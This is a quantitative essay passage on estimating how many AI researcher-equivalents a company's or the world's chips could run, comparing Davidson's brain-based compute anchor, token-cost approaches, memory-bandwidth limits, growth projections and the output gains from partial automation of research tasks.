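Davidson assumed that each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would take 100 times the computation, but generating each token would take only ten times as much, so the chips that trained each new model could run ten times as many copies of it as in the previous generation. This gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. As far as outsiders can tell, GPT-5 didn't follow this pattern. Davidson's rule gives it 5 trillion parameters, while Epoch AI estimates 50 to 300 billion active parameters.

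For a future system that could do all cognitive work, he used about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central value. In one example, training such a system takes 10^36 FLOP, and developers spend another 10^36 FLOP in the same year running copies to do AI research. The number of copies is

10^36 ÷ (3.15×10^7 seconds × 10^16) ≈ 3×10^12,

or 3 trillion. These are not all FLOP that chips physically perform. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures "effective compute", which multiplies physical FLOP by the improvement in algorithms since 2020.

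A copy of GPT-4 uses 10^13 FLOP/s in the first calculation, and the future system uses a thousand times as much in the second. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-4 couldn't do most jobs and a system that could do every job might well need that much more computation. For the same reason, 300,000 copies of GPT-4 were not equivalent to 300,000 workers.

However, the two methods conflict if we extend the first one. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10^36 FLOP produces a model with about 9×10^16 parameters. At 10 tokens per second, it would use 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s, 180 times Davidson's figure of 10^16 FLOP/s. To keep the compute needed to run the model at Davidson's figure, most of the extra training compute has to go into something other than a larger model.

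Davidson's framework allows for that. If a model has to learn from tasks that take months, each training example takes far more computation than one that lasts a few seconds. Dividing 10^36 FLOP by 10^16 FLOP/s gives 10^20 seconds, or about 3 trillion years of practice. His two figures are therefore compatible if future systems learn mainly from very long tasks, but hard to reconcile if training continues to follow the Chinchilla rule.

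For Davidson's purpose, the exact running cost hardly matters. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, prices a brain at about $10 an hour, based on renting ten A100 chips, at 10^14 FLOP/s each, for $1 an hour per chip. Davidson expected that once AI could perform a task, it would usually do so more cheaply than a person. A commenter on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* pointed out that, in the default settings of Davidson's model, training the system takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one copy for a human work year. Anyone with enough compute for the training could therefore run an enormous workforce. If each copy needed a thousand times as much compute as Davidson assumed, the example would still give 3 billion copies.

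### Flat costs, harder tasks and memory

Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost of a token from the best models would stay roughly flat. He had noticed that GPT-4 cost less through the API in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, despite being a much better model. He also argued from theory. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10,000, with a factor of 100 from more hardware and another 100 from better algorithms, the Chinchilla rule implies a model 100 times larger. If better algorithms also make running the model 100 times more efficient, the cost per token stays the same.

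*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, concludes that developers could run many millions of artificial general intelligences, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people. It estimates this as a more than 100,000-fold increase over the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* gives the same multiple for a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees.

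But the cost of an hour of work can rise even if the cost per token stays flat. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week takes 240,000 tokens. GPT-5 can use that many on a programming task that takes a person one hour. So even if he was right about the cost of tokens, using his rate for this kind of work would make the estimated workforce far too large.

Estimates of the number of AI workers in 2030 depend heavily on whether the cost per token is assumed to stay flat. Under that assumption, the 2024 forum post on populations of artificial general intelligence gives about 6 billion workers at Davidson's 10 words per second, for a training run of 1.9×10^29 FLOP. A separate calculation for 2030, based on the number of tokens a chip can produce and a model 100 times the size of GPT-4, gives about 20 million. The brain anchor gives 22 million. The last two estimates are so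 close partly by luck, because they assume different amounts of hardware.

The economic model *GATE* uses the brain-based estimate for the tasks that are hardest to automate, so easier tasks may need less computation. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* explains that the model uses scaling laws, which relate computation to performance, for both training and inference. Golub's *GATE review* asked for a clearer account of how inference costs scale with model size.

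Varying the cost by task is a sensible way to combine the two methods. Suppose a researcher's day consists of seven hours of programming that takes 300,000 tokens an hour and one hour of deciding what to try next, which no current model does well. If we use the brain-hour for that last hour, the day takes

7 × 6×10^16 + 3.6×10^18 ≈ 4×10^18 FLOP,

and OpenAI's chips could support 2.5 million such researchers. The one difficult hour takes 90% of the computation. At *GATE*'s figure for the hardest tasks, about 1.1×10^20 FLOP an hour, the count falls to about 90,000. The total depends almost entirely on the part of the job for which we have no measurements.

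AI 2027's forecasters used memory bandwidth to work out how many copies could run and how fast. This can give a very different answer from a count of FLOP. In Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, a rack of 72 GB200 chips serves many users at once, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Before allowing for losses in practice, the time for a group of U users is the longer of

arithmetic: 1.5 × U milliseconds

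moving data: 869 + 0.5 × U milliseconds.

The rack spends the 869 milliseconds loading the model's weights for each new token. With about 870 users, the two times are equal, and the rack generates 770 tokens a second for each user, 77 times Davidson's human rate. With 100 users, each gets 1,090 tokens a second, but the arithmetic units are busy 16% of the time and the rack's total output falls by a factor of six.

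A forecaster who assumes a few very fast AI researchers has to check the bandwidth. A FLOP-based count is more reliable for many slower ones, as long as the chips have enough memory to hold all the researchers' text.

### How fast the number grows

Let C be the FLOP that a company's chips deliver in a day. The number of eight-hour researchers is then

R = C ÷ (2 × N × T × 8).

The constants don't change over time, so

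growth of R = growth of C − growth of N − growth of T.

This holds exactly for continuously compounded growth rates. With yearly multiples, we divide instead. For example, if C triples, N doubles and T stays the same, R grows by a factor of 1.5. With a fixed brain anchor, the estimate doesn't depend on N or T, so the number of researchers grows at the same rate as computing power.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Computing power was growing at the same rate, and memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year. The table assumes that OpenAI's computing power also grows 3.4-fold a year from October 2025. It shows the number of researchers over three years under different assumptions about N and T, starting with the brain-based count and the count at 300,000 tokens an hour.

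| Assumption | Yearly growth in researchers | At the start | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed brain anchor | 3.4-fold | 350,000 | 14 million |
| N and T both flat | 3.4-fold | 21 million | 820 million |
| N grows with the square root of computing power, T flat | 1.84-fold | 21 million | 130 million |
| The same growth in N, and T doubles every year | 0.92-fold | 21 million | 16 million |

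The third row follows Davidson's assumption about GPT-5 and GPT-6, with training runs growing as fast as the computing power for running models. In the last row, the continuous growth rate is

1.22 − 0.61 − 0.69 = −0.08,

so the number of researchers shrinks by 8% a year even though the hardware more than triples. After three years it is almost down to the brain-based count. Each researcher would be a larger model that thinks for longer, and presumably a better one.

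Doubling T is only an illustration, since T could also fall as models waste fewer tokens. The best evidence on the combined cost comes from a 2026 forum analysis of METR's data. It compared successive frontier models on tasks that each could complete half the time and found that the price of a successful run had not risen relative to the cost of human labour. This gives some support to flat running costs, although if chips get cheaper, prices can stay flat while the FLOP per hour rises.

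Total token use is a poor substitute for these measurements. Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year. If tokens per researcher-hour also rose tenfold because agents reread more text, that growth would represent no extra research.

The price of a million tokens at GPT-4's level fell from about $40 to $0.10 in less than two years. From this trend, Milkweed projected that if running costs kept falling at least tenfold a year, the world's chips could do the work of 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The projection is fair for work that GPT-4 could already do. For harder work, developers use newer models and more tokens, which cancels some of the savings.

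The brain-based estimate can also change over time. In Davidson's model, better software lets the same chips run more AIs. He conservatively assumed that software for training advanced AI had been doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, or improving 1.32-fold a year. Combined with 3.4-fold annual growth in computing power, this would increase the number of AI researchers 4.5-fold a year.

### Choosing a method by purpose

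A company that wants to know how much of this year's programming it could hand to agents should measure tokens. It should run the model it plans to use on a sample of its own tasks, include the failures and count cached text separately. A company that runs its own models can measure chip time directly, which makes both N and utilisation unnecessary. For those tasks, the result is better than any estimate derived from the brain, but it may not apply to other kinds of work or to next year's model.

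Human word rates are harder to recommend. They were a reasonable substitute when models mostly answered questions in a single reply and nobody had measured how many tokens an hour of work took. Now they are mainly useful as an upper limit on the number of workers.

No AI system can yet do a researcher's whole job, so there are no runs to measure. Extrapolating from current models means guessing how large the future model will be and how many tokens it will need, and the growth table shows how quickly those guesses diverge. The brain is at least an example of a system that does the job. But Carlsmith's range is too wide to show even whether AI researchers running on OpenAI's chips would outnumber the people at the frontier laboratories.

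A forecaster should therefore use the whole range and check whether the conclusion holds at both ends. Davidson's conclusion does, because 3 trillion copies leave so much room for error. A conclusion about a single company in the next year or two might not. As evidence arrives from systems that do more of the job, measured token counts should gradually replace the brain-based estimate, starting with the tasks those systems complete reliably.

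The chips counted should also suit the question being asked. Davidson counted the copies that could run on the hardware used for training. A commenter on the 2024 forum post objected that a company with artificial general intelligence could outbid almost everyone else for rented computing power, because it could turn that power directly into valuable work. The company's own chips may be the right ones to count for questions about the first few weeks, while the world's total may be better for questions about the following years.

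### When AI can do only part of the job

The most serious objection to all these counts is that they describe complete workers, while current systems do only some of a researcher's tasks. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that if current models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could produce the output of millions of engineers working on AI research, compared with probably under 10,000 human researchers at the frontier. But it puts the actual gain in those researchers' productivity at perhaps 3% to 30%.

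Davidson gives a way to calculate the effect. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles their output per task. If the AIs at least keep up on their half, total output doubles. With unlimited AIs, output can rise further, but the unautomated tasks hold it back. Davidson's best guess is that this adds at most another factor of four, for a total of eight. In general, when AI can do a share x of the tasks, unlimited AIs multiply output by

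1 ÷ (1 − x)^3.

The same model gives the result for a limited number of AIs. If there are A times as many AI researchers as human ones, and each does as much on an automated task as a person would, output grows by a factor of

[x × (A ÷ x)^(−0.5) + (1 − x) × (1 ÷ (1 − x))^(−0.5)]^(−2).

The first term covers the automated tasks and the second covers the rest. The exponent of −0.5 means that extra work on one task makes up poorly for missing work on another. The table compares the brain-based count with the count at 10 tokens per second, both for a human workforce of 10,000.

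| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with 350,000 AIs | Output with 174 million AIs | Output with unlimited AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 7.9 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 32 times | 690 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 36 times | 14,000 times | 1 million times |

If AI does 50% of the job, a 500-fold difference in the number of AIs changes research output by only a third, but if AI does 99%, the same difference changes output nearly 400-fold. The choice between the brain and token methods therefore has little effect on output while AI does half the job or less, and a very large effect once AI can do almost all of it.

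The larger figures in the table are far too high for real research, because the formula leaves out experiments and equipment. Davidson's full model includes them, and his "wild guess" is that unlimited AIs with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. The exponent is also uncertain. If one difficult task could hold up everything else, even the gains at 50% would be smaller.

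The *Takeoff speeds report* proposes counting the remote human workers who would have added the same value without the AI, instead of counting copies of the AI. If people and AI together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 people would have made without AI, their combined output is 1,000 remote-worker equivalents, whether the company ran a hundred copies or a million. This is hard to measure because someone has to estimate how long the same progress would have taken without AI.
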